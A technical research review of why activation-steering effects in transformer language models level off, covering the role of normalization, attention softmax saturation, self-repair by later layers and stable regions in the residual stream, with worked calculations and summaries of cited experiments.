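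In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model, which has linear logits and no normalization, the formula for the slope implies that cross-entropy keeps rising almost linearly at large doses. A plateau therefore suggests that the logits are bounded.

The plateau is a less direct test of whether the logits converge to exactly LN(v)Wᵀ. An average over a million tokens could stay flat while individual predictions still changed, and the plateau would look much the same if the logits converged to something else. Comparing the steered logits with LN(v)Wᵀ for each prompt would test the limit directly.

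The proposition also doesn't establish how quickly the model approaches the guaranteed limit. The model could get close at a relative dose of 3 or of 300, depending on how large the later updates in R(α) are compared with αv.

### The direct path outgrows the indirect path

Step 3 of the proof implies that as the dose increases, the direct path's contribution grows without limit while the indirect path's stays bounded. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying property "layernorm blindness". Attention and the MLP receive no information about the length of the stream, so their updates don't grow with it. If a dose makes the stream ten times longer, the later layers still write updates of roughly ordinary size.

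A feature in the middle of a network may act mainly by activating later features, which then promote the right words. Such a feature seems likely to lose its effect at large coefficients, once its own direction outweighs the later features' updates. This is an inference from the proposition, and no experiment described here has tested it directly.

A small calculation shows what the curve would look like. Let the stream be 100 long where v enters. Later layers respond by writing up to 200 units of a direction u that promotes the concept's words, in proportion to v's share after normalization. The rest of the final stream is 300 long, v itself promotes none of the concept's words, and all the directions are at right angles. The share of u after the final normalization is then:

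| α | 50 | 100 | 173 | 400 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of u | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The share peaks at α = √(100 × 300) ≈ 173 and then falls toward zero, unlike the readout with fixed weights, which kept 80% of its peak. Up to the peak, adding more of v increases the later layers' output proportionally faster than it lengthens the stream. Beyond the peak, their output can grow little more, while the stream keeps getting longer.

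There is reasonable evidence that, at ordinary coefficients, much of a steering vector's effect comes from how later layers respond to it. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train single steering vectors that improve a model's mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the next-to-last layer raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 14.3% to 36.9%. A vector at the last layer, which can only affect the output directly, raised it to 29.4%. When they added the next-to-last-layer vector after the final block instead of before it, so that no layer could respond to it, its effect on the output was comparable to that of the last-layer vector.

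In their measurements at the end of the network, vectors added at any layer before the last shifted the residual stream in similar directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75. Yet when the shift from a much earlier layer reached a later one, it was nearly at a right angle to the vector trained there. If the skip connections had carried the vectors to the end unchanged, the final shifts would have differed as much as the vectors did.

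The proposition also lets us predict where a curve will end up without running the model, because multiplying LN(v) by the unembedding matrix gives the limiting logits. If the concept's words have high probability under these logits, the effect should level off at a high value. Otherwise, an effect that rises at moderate coefficients must eventually fall, though perhaps only at coefficients larger than anyone would use.

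When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered with a coefficient of 200, the ten most likely next tokens included "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, and "murderous" and "terror" for evil. When they steered early layers, the dominant tokens were less often related to the concept, as expected if later layers have to turn an early vector into words. They attribute this to the known weakness of early-layer steering, which is compatible with that explanation. In generated text, the concept's presence mostly followed an S-curve and stayed high at large coefficients. However, they instructed their judge model to accept any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense, so the high plateau is weak evidence that the answers were still usable.

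### A flooded stream in GPT-2 XL

In one informal experiment, the direct path dominated the output. The experimenter added a vector with a huge coefficient to the stream at layer 20 of GPT-2 XL, an older 48-layer model, at a few early token positions. A tuned lens, which translates each layer's stream into a next-token prediction, showed that the output distribution at those positions was already settled at layer 20. The later blocks still added their updates, but these were tiny compared with the injected vector, and the final normalization removed the extra length.

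The rest of the text could still be reasonable. Attention at later positions used normalized versions of the overwritten streams, so the huge coefficient did not carry over to those positions. If the early tokens mattered little for what followed, overwriting them did little harm. These observations come from plots of a few runs, without a systematic sweep, but they match the proposition closely. They also suggest that the coefficient at which text breaks down depends heavily on how many positions a researcher steers.

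### A normalization step that weakened a trained vector

Sinii and colleagues found that normalization limited steering at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of their single-layer vectors brought average accuracy to between 35% and 40%, including those at layers 22 (35.5%) and 25 (38.2%), but the vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only 20.9% and 21.1%. Always choosing the most likely token narrowed the gap but did not close it.

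To find the cause, they trained new vectors at successive points between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25. Moving the vector across a single step, layer 25's input normalization, largely restored performance. This result ruled out both the information available at that depth and the later layers as the cause.

This case shows that passing through a normalization can remove much of a vector's effect. It does not show that the effect levels off as the vector gets longer, because each vector's length was set during training and not varied afterwards. It is also unclear why this normalization would weaken the effect more than the others. The residual stream vector may be unusually long at that point, or the learned constants may be small for the entries that matter, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

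### Streams that grow with depth

The coefficient at which these effects begin depends on the length of the residual stream, which changes a great deal from layer to layer. In GPT-2 XL, the length grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to a factor of 4.9. A coefficient equal to the stream's length at layer 5 is therefore only 0.2 times its length at layer 41. The stream grows similarly in many other models, though in some Pythia and GPT-Neo models it gets shorter again in the last layers.

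Normalization may be one reason the stream grows with depth. To delete something from the stream, a layer would have to write its exact negative, which is hard because normalization removes the stream's length from the layer's input. Writing new information slightly larger than the old has nearly the same effect, because the next normalization shrinks the old information. This explanation is a conjecture, but the weights of GPT-2 XL give it some support. The matrices that determine what attention writes get larger with depth at about the same rate as the stream, so training appears to have built the growth into the model.

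Because the stream grows across layers, different parts of the network saturate at different steering coefficients. Suppose the stream has length 100 at the steered layer and would normally reach 490 by the end, and that the later layers add about as much as usual. Then v needs a coefficient of about 200 to take up a 0.9 share at the next normalization, and about 1,000 to take up the same share at the final one. In the wide range between these coefficients, nearby layers receive almost nothing but v, while the output still depends mostly on what they and later layers write in response. The output there need not resemble either the unsteered model's output or the limit in Proposition 4.1, and this range is a natural place to look for incoherent text.

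The residual stream in GPT-2 XL has a far larger norm at the first token than at any other, so a coefficient that overwhelms the stream at other tokens may barely affect it at the first. Averages that include the first token can make the steering vector look smaller, relative to the stream, than it is for the rest of the text.

In another informal experiment, the experimenter steered instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral models towards safer answers at layers between 40% and 90% of the way through each model. The coefficient at each layer was proportional to the average stream length there. A multiplier of 1 improved safety in all four models, and a multiplier of 3 made all four collapse. The experimenter tested so few multipliers that the models' true thresholds for collapse could still differ considerably.

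### Models that also normalize their outputs

Everything so far assumes pre-norm blocks. Patrawala and colleagues describe two other designs. Gemma 2 normalizes both the input and the output of each sublayer (a single attention or MLP step), so the stream becomes x + LN(Sublayer(LN(x))). OLMo 2 normalizes the output but not the input, giving x + LN(Sublayer(x)), and has a separate normalization inside attention.

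Gemma 2 still normalizes each sublayer's input, so the ceiling on downstream features remains. In an ordinary pre-norm model, a sublayer's update can shrink when the prompt's features lose their share of the input. Gemma 2 instead rescales the update to a standard size, however weak the raw output was. A large steering coefficient can therefore change the direction of later layers' updates but has little effect on their size.

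Proposition 4.1 should carry over, since its proof requires only that the updates be bounded, and normalizing the outputs bounds them directly. The experiments offer limited support for this. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the cross-entropy plateau in eleven models, including the 1- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, which also normalizes both inputs and outputs.

OLMo 2 should behave differently inside the MLP, which receives the residual stream without normalization. The input to a single neuron, w·(h + αv) + b, therefore grows linearly with the steering coefficient α, and the cap applies only afterwards, when the model normalizes the MLP's output. A plot of one neuron's response to steering might show no saturation, even where the MLP's effect on the stream has levelled off. The eleven models did not include OLMo 2, so this is a prediction from its architecture.

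## Attention scores and softmax saturation

A steering curve could also level off because of the softmax inside attention. Steering might raise some attention scores until nearly all the weight sits on one position, after which a larger coefficient would change nothing. This is mathematically possible but unlikely when a researcher steers every position, as most do.

An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalized stream at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. Position i's score for position j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. A softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. The queries and keys therefore determine how much each position's value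 contributes to the output.

With two keys, the weight on the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between the scores. Gaps of 2, 4 and 8 give weights of 0.88, 0.98 and 0.9997, so doubling the gap from 4 to 8 raises the weight by less than 0.02. Longer prompts have more keys, so the weight saturates at a larger gap. With 1,000 lower-scoring keys that all have the same score, a gap of 8 gives a weight of only 0.75, and a weight of 0.98 requires a gap of about 11.

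A head's output can keep changing as the steering coefficient grows, even after its attention weights have saturated, because steering may still change the value vector at the position that receives nearly all the attention. The output stops changing only once that value vector does too.

### How normalization limits the scores

Queries and keys are computed from the normalized residual stream, which limits their size and therefore the size of the attention scores. The learned query and key matrices determine whether that limit is high enough for the softmax to saturate.

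Trained heads can produce large gaps between attention scores. Many put much of their weight on an "attention sink", usually the first token, even when it contains nothing relevant. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that sinks form when a head has enough dimensions to keep the sink's key far from the other keys. Increasing each head from 8 to 128 dimensions steadily strengthened the sinks. To produce similar gaps, a steering vector would have to point in a direction to which a head is similarly sensitive.

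### A shift shared by every key cancels

Suppose a researcher adds the same vector at every position, just after normalization. The query changes by λr_q and every key by λr_k, where λ is the strength and r_q and r_k are the vector's projections into query and key space. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, expand the new score into the old one plus three terms, each divided by the same square root:

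- λ(q_i · r_k), which is the same for every key;
- λ²(r_q · r_k), which is also the same for every key;
- λ(r_q · k_j), which differs between keys.

The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so terms shared by all keys cancel. For example, raising scores of 3 and 1 to 8 and 6 leaves the weights at 0.88 and 0.12. *DISCO* (2025) proves the same result for a vector added to the keys alone. The λ² term grows fastest with the dose, but all keys share it, so it has no effect on the weights. Only the change to the query affects them, and it moves weight towards keys that already align with r_q.

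In this set-up the gap grows in proportion to λ, so a large enough strength would concentrate attention. A vector added to the residual stream must first pass through normalization, which changes the outcome. Assume that the stream has the same length at every position and that v is perpendicular to it. At relative dose r, the gap between two keys is then (G₀ + rG)/(1 + r²), where G₀ is the unsteered gap and G is the gap that a query pointing along v would give the same two unsteered keys. With G₀ = 0 and G = 8:

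| Relative dose | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with a frozen normalization factor | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 80 |
| Actual gap | 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Weight on the higher-scoring key | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

The attention weight nearly saturates at a relative dose of 1, then falls back towards an even split at higher doses. This result is derived from the attention formula, not measured, and it covers only the first attention layer after the steered point.

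Real streams differ in length between positions, so normalization rescales the added vector unequally and the shift no longer cancels completely. With lengths of 50 and 100 and a coefficient of 100, v's share of the normalized stream is 0.89 at one position and 0.71 at the other. At a coefficient of 1,000 the shares are nearly equal, at 0.999 and 0.995, so this effect is also strongest at moderate coefficients and fades at large ones.

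### Hard steering at every position makes the keys alike

At very large doses, the normalized stream at every steered position points almost exactly along v. The keys become nearly identical, the score gaps shrink to zero, and each of n positions receives a weight of about 1/n. Attention spreads out, which is the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. *Gradient Flow Structure and Quantitative Dynamics of Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2026) proves a related result for an idealized head without steering. As the token vectors cluster together, the entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, rises to its maximum of log n.

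The value vectors at different positions also converge, so the head's output is the same whichever position it attends to. This convergence is the only reason the output stops changing as the steering coefficient increases.

Positional encoding in many current models rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so identical contents still get different scores at different distances. At large coefficients, attention would still favor certain distances, but this bias would not keep sharpening.

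An unsteered first token is a more serious exception. Some researchers deliberately don't steer it, as in He and colleagues' refusal experiments, and in GPT-2 XL its residual stream has such a large norm that an ordinary coefficient barely affects it. In either case, its key stays distinct while the other keys converge. Attention could collapse onto the first token at large coefficients if the steered queries still match its key. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the first token would get 94% of the weight if its score were 8 higher than the rest, but less than 4% if it were 2 higher. These are again derivations, and the size of the gap would differ between heads.

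### Steering a single position

Concentration is most plausible when a researcher steers only one token. The other keys don't change, so there is no shared shift to cancel. As the steering coefficient grows, the steered token's key approaches the key of a residual stream that points along v. Later positions will put most of their attention weight on the token if that key scores far above the others, and almost none if it scores far below them. In both cases the response levels off because the key stops changing.

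A similar effect occurs in unsteered models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that attention sinks consistently appear in the layers after one token acquires a "massive activation", a few extremely large entries in its residual stream. The comparison is loose because training shaped the later layers around those activations, but not around an arbitrary steering vector.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, calculated how strongly one position must be steered to match the effect of steering many. If the attention weights stay fixed, each steered position contributes to a head's output in proportion to its weight. For example, if 128 steered positions together hold 40% of the weight and one of them holds 2%, steering that one alone takes 20 times the strength to have the same effect.

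A test of this rule in OLMo 3 7B compared 128 positions steered at a strength of 0.1 with a single position steered at various strengths. Over 100 prompts, the predicted strength gave the smallest average error in the attention output of all those tried. Since the rule assumes fixed attention weights, this suggests that steering had not changed them much at this dose, although the output error is only indirect evidence. The derivation also leaves out normalization, which makes the single token's key and value stop changing at large doses in a real model. Extra strength therefore cannot replace extra positions indefinitely.

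### Experiments that change the scores directly

The clearest example of saturation is in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026). Its method, DIRECTER, multiplies the keys of the instruction tokens in a prompt by a factor α, which multiplies their attention scores by α too. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of generated tokens that changed levelled off at an α of about 100, and accuracy on an instruction-following test was stable for α from 10 to 100,000.

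Such early saturation is unsurprising given the softmax. If two instruction tokens have scores that differ by 0.1, multiplying both scores by 100 widens the gap to 10, which puts more than 99.99% of their combined weight on the higher-scoring token. But DIRECTER also has a safeguard that helps keep accuracy flat. It accepts a steered prediction only if the unsteered model gave the new top token at least half the probability of its own top token. Otherwise, it halves the number of steered layers and repeats the check. When Kang and Kim steered a fixed number of layers without this safeguard, accuracy fell steeply as they steered more layers.

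DIRECTER also differs from adding a feature to the residual stream. It scales keys after normalization, so the scores can grow without limit, and it changes only the instruction tokens, so there is no shift common to all tokens for the softmax to cancel. Its plateau shows how a softmax behaves when score gaps are very large, but ordinary steering may never produce such gaps.

In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) changed attention scores directly in three audio language models. Each recording contained six speakers, and the task was to describe what one of them talked about. In 100 selected heads, Das added a constant B to the scores of the chosen speaker's segment and subtracted B from the scores of the other five. The models described the chosen speaker's topic in 90.7% to 99.0% of trials, compared with 6% to 16% without the change. The effect had already saturated at B = 5, far below the 10,000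 used in other tests.

Some of the selected heads' attention still fell outside the chosen segment at B = 5, but almost none did at B = 10,000. The behaviour therefore levelled off before the attention weights reached their limit. A flat behavioural curve is poor evidence that all the attention has moved to one place, even when the intervention acts only on attention.

Luo and colleagues come closest to measuring attention across a steering sweep. They added vectors to the queries, which again bypasses the stream's normalization, and tracked each head's "focus set", the smallest set of tokens that held 80% of its attention before steering. This set lost attention more often as the steering strength increased. At a strength of 4, it lost at least a tenth of the head's total attention in 31% of cases and at least a quarter in 10%, where each head at each generated token counts as one case.

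This measure cannot distinguish between attention that spreads out and attention that concentrates on one previously minor token. Either could explain the errors that followed. When Luo and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards power-seeking at a strength of 5, the model wrongly claimed that information was missing in 11 of 100 maths problems. In one case, it said the prompt did not give the cost of a pizza delivery, although the prompt gave it as $15.

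Luo and colleagues removed the parts of their steering vectors that moved attention away from the focus tokens, in the 20% of attention heads most prone to this shift. Losses of at least a tenth became about a third as common, while the vectors kept over 95% of their effect on the target behaviours. Shifted attention may therefore explain more of the damage at high steering strengths than of the plateau in the target effect.

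### Does ordinary steering work through attention weights?

No one appears to have published measurements of attention entropy, or of the largest attention weight, across a range of coefficients for a feature added to the residual stream. The available evidence comes from experiments that each used a single steering strength. Luo and colleagues left residual-stream steering to future work because it changes queries, keys, values and MLP outputs at once.

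*Steering Where to Listen* (Lin and Lee, 2026) shows that a vector in the residual stream can redirect attention. Lin and Lee steered audio language models with the difference between activations for two instructions, one to focus on the meaningful part of a recording and one to focus on all of it. This increased the share of attention on the audio, especially in later layers. A vector built by contrasting the presence and absence of audio left that share largely unchanged. They used only one strength, 0.1, so the experiment gives no information about saturation.

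For refusal, however, changes in the attention weights contribute little to the steering effect. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B at every position, including the prompt. To generate each new token, they saved the attention weights from a run without steering and reused them in a run with steering. This reduced the steering effect by only 8.83% on average. Freezing the value vectors instead reduced it by 64%.

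The formula for attention helps explain the difference. If steering adds the same vector to every value, the weighted average moves by exactly that vector, because the weights add up to one. A head therefore passes on this part of the steering signal regardless of which positions it copies from. When Cheng and colleagues removed only this direct contribution in another test, the steering effect dropped by 47%. Because this contribution does not depend on the attention weights, their saturation could not cap it, though normalization still would.

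Sinii and colleagues found a similar pattern with their mathematics vector for the next-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the next block, adding the vector to the queries or keys of any single head had little effect. Adding it to the values of one particular head recovered the part of the gain that was lost when the vector bypassed attention. In Llama 3.1 8B, no single head accounted for the missing part, so several may have acted together.

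Attention can also matter little. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), removing entire attention layers, one at a time, barely changed how often Gemma 3 27B reported an injected concept. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports a change of less than 3% after removing the five most important heads in any one layer. Other layers may have compensated for each removal, so attention layers could still contribute jointly.

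The refusal experiment is the strongest evidence against attention saturation as a general explanation. If steering works almost as well with the attention weights frozen, their saturation is unlikely to make steering effects level off. But Cheng and colleagues studied one concept at coefficients that worked well, and attention weights could matter more at coefficients where the text breaks down.

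## Correction by later layers: self-repair and stable regions

Later layers can weaken steering by writing output to the residual stream that cancels part of the added vector. Researchers found this kind of compensation, called self-repair, when they removed parts of a model and its output changed less than expected. Self-repair happens within one forward pass, unlike a model correcting itself in words partway through an answer.

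### Later layers make up for missing parts

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, had a 7-billion-parameter model complete factual sentences, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how much every other layer directly raised or lowered the logit of the model's top answer. In one example, when they replaced attention layer 18's output, attention layer 20 raised the answer's logit substantially more than before. They named this compensation the Hydra effect. On average, the later layers made up for only part of the loss.

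Many of the later MLP layers had less effect after the replacement. These MLPs normally lowered the answer's logit when attention raised it, and they lowered it less when attention's contribution shrank. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so training with missing parts cannot explain the compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual sentences to ordinary text. A head's direct effect (DE) is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token by the direct path. If no later component responded to the head, replacing its output would change the logit by exactly the change in its direct effect. Self-repair is the discrepancy:

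self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for the heads of several models, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, and for any one head it varied so much from token to token that no fixed percentage describes it. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, so the model predicted the correct token better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to the effect of removing the head.

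### Normalization does some of the repairing

In Pythia models, attention and the MLP of each layer run side by side, so only the final normalization comes after the heads in the last layer. Those heads showed self-repair too. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, and normalization then enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda express the effect on the logit as

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

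where S is the normalization factor before the change and S′ the factor after it. In other words, the new logit is the old one plus the change in direct effect, all multiplied by S/S′. Even a small change in the factor matters, because it multiplies the whole logit. If the logit is 10, a head with a direct effect of 0.5 disappears, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to normalization.

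The formula also covers adding a vector. Suppose a token has a logit of 10 and steering directly adds 5. If the added vector is perpendicular to the final stream and has the same length, S/S′ is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The first term is then −2.9 and the second is 3.5. The net gain is about 0.6, so normalization offsets nearly nine tenths of the direct gain.

Steering is more effective than this logit suggests, because normalization shrinks the other tokens' logits too. A competing token that started at 8 and got nothing from the added vector drops to 5.7, so the first token's lead grows from 2 to about 5 even though its own logit barely rises. A logit that levels off under steering is therefore poor evidence that the token's lead over other tokens has levelled off.

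### Erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to erasure neurons in the MLP layers, which normally cancel part of an earlier component's output. When that component is removed, these neurons write less, which restores part of the lost logit. A small set of neurons accounts for most of this effect, and the set differs between prompts.

All of these experiments removed components, and their findings do not apply equally well to adding a feature. The normalization formula applies exactly because it is arithmetic. Erasure plausibly applies too, since neurons that erase less when a component is absent might erase more when its output is unusually strong. The Hydra effect is harder to apply, because a backup layer that compensates for a missing component has no obvious role when a researcher adds more of something already present.

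Steering also differs from removing a component in scale. Removal reduces the component from its normal strength to zero, whereas steering often goes far above normal strength, where the same neurons could respond quite differently.

### Removing a sparse feature hurts more than doubling it

Jack Lindsey made an early comparison of removing and amplifying features in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer model. On text where a feature was active, he either set its activation to zero or doubled it, and measured the increase in the model's loss. According to the summary by Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), removing a feature affected performance significantly more than doubling it.

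Going from f to 0 and going from f to 2f move the stream by the same distance, so the size of the disturbance cannot explain the difference.

The loss would be asymmetric even if later layers did not correct for extra activation, so the asymmetry alone doesn't show that they do. If the correct token's log-odds are 3 and an active feature supplies 2 of that, removing the feature raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.31, while doubling it lowers the loss to 0.007. The feature was active because it suited the text, so more of it does little harm. The experiment also left only one layer after the intervention, which gave correction little opportunity to build up. Lindsey called the results preliminary, and they concern the quality of predictions in general, not whether a feature's own effect saturates.

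### Correction measured under amplification

The measurement closest to steering comes from Patrawala and colleagues, who amplified a layer's output instead of removing it. They first looked at unmodified models and found that in five of seven families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, what one layer adds to the stream partly opposes what the previous layer added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averages about −0.2, and the opposition occurs mostly in the first two thirds of the network. Layers further apart do not show it. The pattern is absent early in training and strengthens as pretraining continues.

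To test whether the next layer really responds to the previous one, researchers multiplied a layer's contribution by factors between 0 and 2. The next layer's output opposed the contribution more strongly as the factor rose, and the relationship was almost linear. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output sometimes pointed in the same direction as the contribution had, which resembles self-repair. At larger factors, beyond roughly two or three times the original, the opposition began to weaken, apart from some outliers.

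These curves come from five randomly chosen tokens per layer in Llama 3.1 8B. They show cosine similarity, which measures the direction of the correction but not its size. Patrawala and colleagues also scaled a layer's entire output, which is less targeted than adding a single feature. They conjecture that a steering vector may have to exceed the next layer's capacity for correction before it works, which would explain why Anthropic needed up to ten times a feature's natural maximum.

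Patrawala and colleagues' analysis of small changes shows how much the correction depends on direction. For certain directions, the next layer responds to a small change Δ by adding about λΔ, so the total change becomes about (1 + λ)Δ. They calculated λ for the fifty such directions along which the previous layer's output was largest, which together account for only a little over 15% of that output's variance. Where the opposing pattern was present, the values clustered around −1, which means the next layer cancels the change completely, and around 0.5, which means it increases the change by half. In neighbouring layers without the pattern, most values were near zero.

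Two steering vectors of the same length could therefore have very different effects one layer later. The calculation is reliable only for small changes, up to about a tenth of the previous layer's contribution, so it is of little use for predicting the effect of a coefficient large enough to dominate the residual stream.

### A correction with a limit delays the effect

It might seem that correction by later layers would flatten a curve at high doses. Whether it does depends on how the correction grows. Suppose later layers cancel 80% of whatever a researcher adds. In one case they always manage 80%, and in the other they can never cancel more than 40 units:

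| Coefficient | Left over if correction stays at 80% | Left over if correction stops at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 20 | 60 |
| 200 | 40 | 160 |

A proportional correction makes the curve shallower but leaves it straight, whereas a limited correction makes it start slowly and then steepen, which is the opposite of saturation. A limited correction matches the weakening that Patrawala and colleagues saw at high amplification. It also matches how some features have no visible effect until the coefficient is fairly large.

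Self-repair could cause a plateau only if later layers fully cancelled each increase in the coefficient, and a reversal only if they cancelled more than was added. Rushing and Nanda observed overcorrection on individual tokens. But in a pre-norm model, normalization limits how much each later layer can add to the residual stream, so the correction must eventually fall behind a growing coefficient. Self-repair therefore explains a weak response at small coefficients better than a plateau at large ones.

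### Flat regions with sharp edges

If later layers cancel small changes almost completely, the output should stay the same until a change becomes too big to cancel. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found something like this in GPT-2 small. They rotated the residual stream vector near the start of the network, at the last token of a short text, towards a random direction without changing its length. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started from an artificial vector with the same overall statistics as real activations, the probabilities changed immediately.

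Adding a steering vector perpendicular to the stream turns the stream by 40° when the vector is 0.84 times as long as the stream. So in that model, a researcher could add a vector in a random direction, almost as long as the stream, and see very little effect.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took real activations from two prompts after the first layer, moved from one to the other in a straight line over fifty steps, and measured how far the final residual stream moved. The prompts could differ only in the last word, as in "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". For dissimilar prompts, the output stayed close to the first prompt's, changed sharply over a short stretch, and then stayed close to the second's. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions.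 For similar prompts, the output changed at a steadier rate.

Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters showed a sharper jump as model size increased. The jump also sharpened during training, and in untrained models the curve was close to a straight line. Results were similar in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma.

### Why a network might ignore small changes

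One explanation starts from superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions. The features' directions must then overlap slightly, so every active feature adds a little unwanted activation to many others. A network that computes with such features needs a way to ignore this interference, such as neurons with thresholds. A neuron that responds only above 0.3 ignores an accidental activation of 0.05 but still detects a feature at full strength.

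This would make random directions especially harmless. In a space with 1,000 perpendicular feature directions, a random vector of length 1 has a component of only about 0.03 along a typical feature, well below the threshold, while a vector of the same length pointing along one feature has a component of 1 on that feature. Steering with a feature should therefore leave the flat region at a smaller vector length than steering in a random direction.

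Heimersheim and Mendel seemed to confirm this when they rotated activations towards other real activations, a rough stand-in for features, and saw the output change sooner. Heimersheim later became less confident in the result. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that such comparisons depend heavily on the random directions chosen as a baseline. Errors in SAE reconstructions had looked abnormally disruptive in earlier work, but no longer did with a better baseline. They also found that feature directions from sparser SAEs, which use fewer features per token, had more influence on the output.

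### The flatness comes from the MLPs

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, traced the flat regions in GPT-2 Large to its MLPs. Like Janiak and colleagues, they shifted the residual stream gradually from one real activation to another, and they recorded it after each later layer. The flat regions became flatter and the jump sharper with each layer. The flat regions vanished when they froze every MLP's output at its average over the path, but freezing the attention outputs in the same way had little effect.

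They repeated the experiment in a version of GPT-2 Large that other researchers had retrained to work without LayerNorm, and the curves were almost identical. Stable regions therefore don't require normalization, although the model was originally trained with LayerNorm, and its MLPs may have taken over part of LayerNorm's role. Stable regions don't seem to require opposition between neighbouring layers either, because Patrawala and colleagues found none in GPT-2.

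This suggests that adding the same feature later in the network should have a more gradual effect, because fewer MLPs remain to sharpen the response. Janiak and colleagues saw a hint of this in Qwen2-1.5B, where the jump was smoother for changes made after the seventh layer than after the first. Many steering experiments add the feature around the middle layers, while the clearest stable regions appear for changes made near the start.

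### Do features leave the flat region sooner?

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) compared two candidate feature directions with mixtures of the two, rather than comparing a feature with a random direction. If a model treats features differently from other directions, a perturbation along a mixture should have to be larger than one along either feature direction alone to have the same effect.

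They rotated the residual stream at layer 2 and measured how far it moved at the second-to-last layer. For each direction they recorded the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest rotation at which that movement passed a threshold. They set the threshold at half the largest response along the less responsive of the two pure directions, so the angle is closer to the middle of the rise than to the edge of the flat region.

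Their model of the response raises the amount along each feature direction to a power p before adding the amounts up. Write x and y for the amounts along the two directions, each divided by the amount that breaks the plateau by itself. A mixture then breaks the plateau when

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

When p = 2, the boundary is a circle, so only the total size matters. With a larger p, the boundary bulges towards a square, and an even mixture has to be larger than a pure direction to reach it. The ratio of the two sizes is 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1 for p = 2, 1.05 for p = 2.3, 1.12 for p = 3, and approaches 1.41 as p grows.

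| Type of direction in Gemma-2-9B | Median p | Mean p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (difference between matched prompts) | 2.30 | 2.42 |
| SAE decoder directions | 2.19 | 2.28 |
| Directions optimized to change later layers | 2.16 | 2.21 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.02 | 2.05 |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 |

The contrastive directions covered concepts such as gender, wealth, natural languages and programming languages. Their p stayed above 2 in all six models tested, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. As Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim turned the directions from the concepts towards random directions, p fell steadily towards 2. The result for SAE directions comes from Gemma alone.

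The difference is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture must be only about 5% larger than a pure direction. The true difference could be larger, because a contrastive vector only approximates the direction the model uses. In a small artificial network with exactly known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true features but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

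A p above 2 shows that a model responds more to these directions than to their mixtures, but not why. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that the flat regions might come from a general robustness acquired in training, or from a tendency to pull unusual activations back towards the normal range. They also searched for directions that maximize p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so a large p does not prove that a direction is a feature.

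Differences in how strongly a model responds to each direction matter more for choosing a coefficient. The most responsive directions changed next-token probabilities up to about 70 times as much as the least responsive ones. Two features steered at the same relative strength could therefore easily be on opposite sides of the edge of a stable region.

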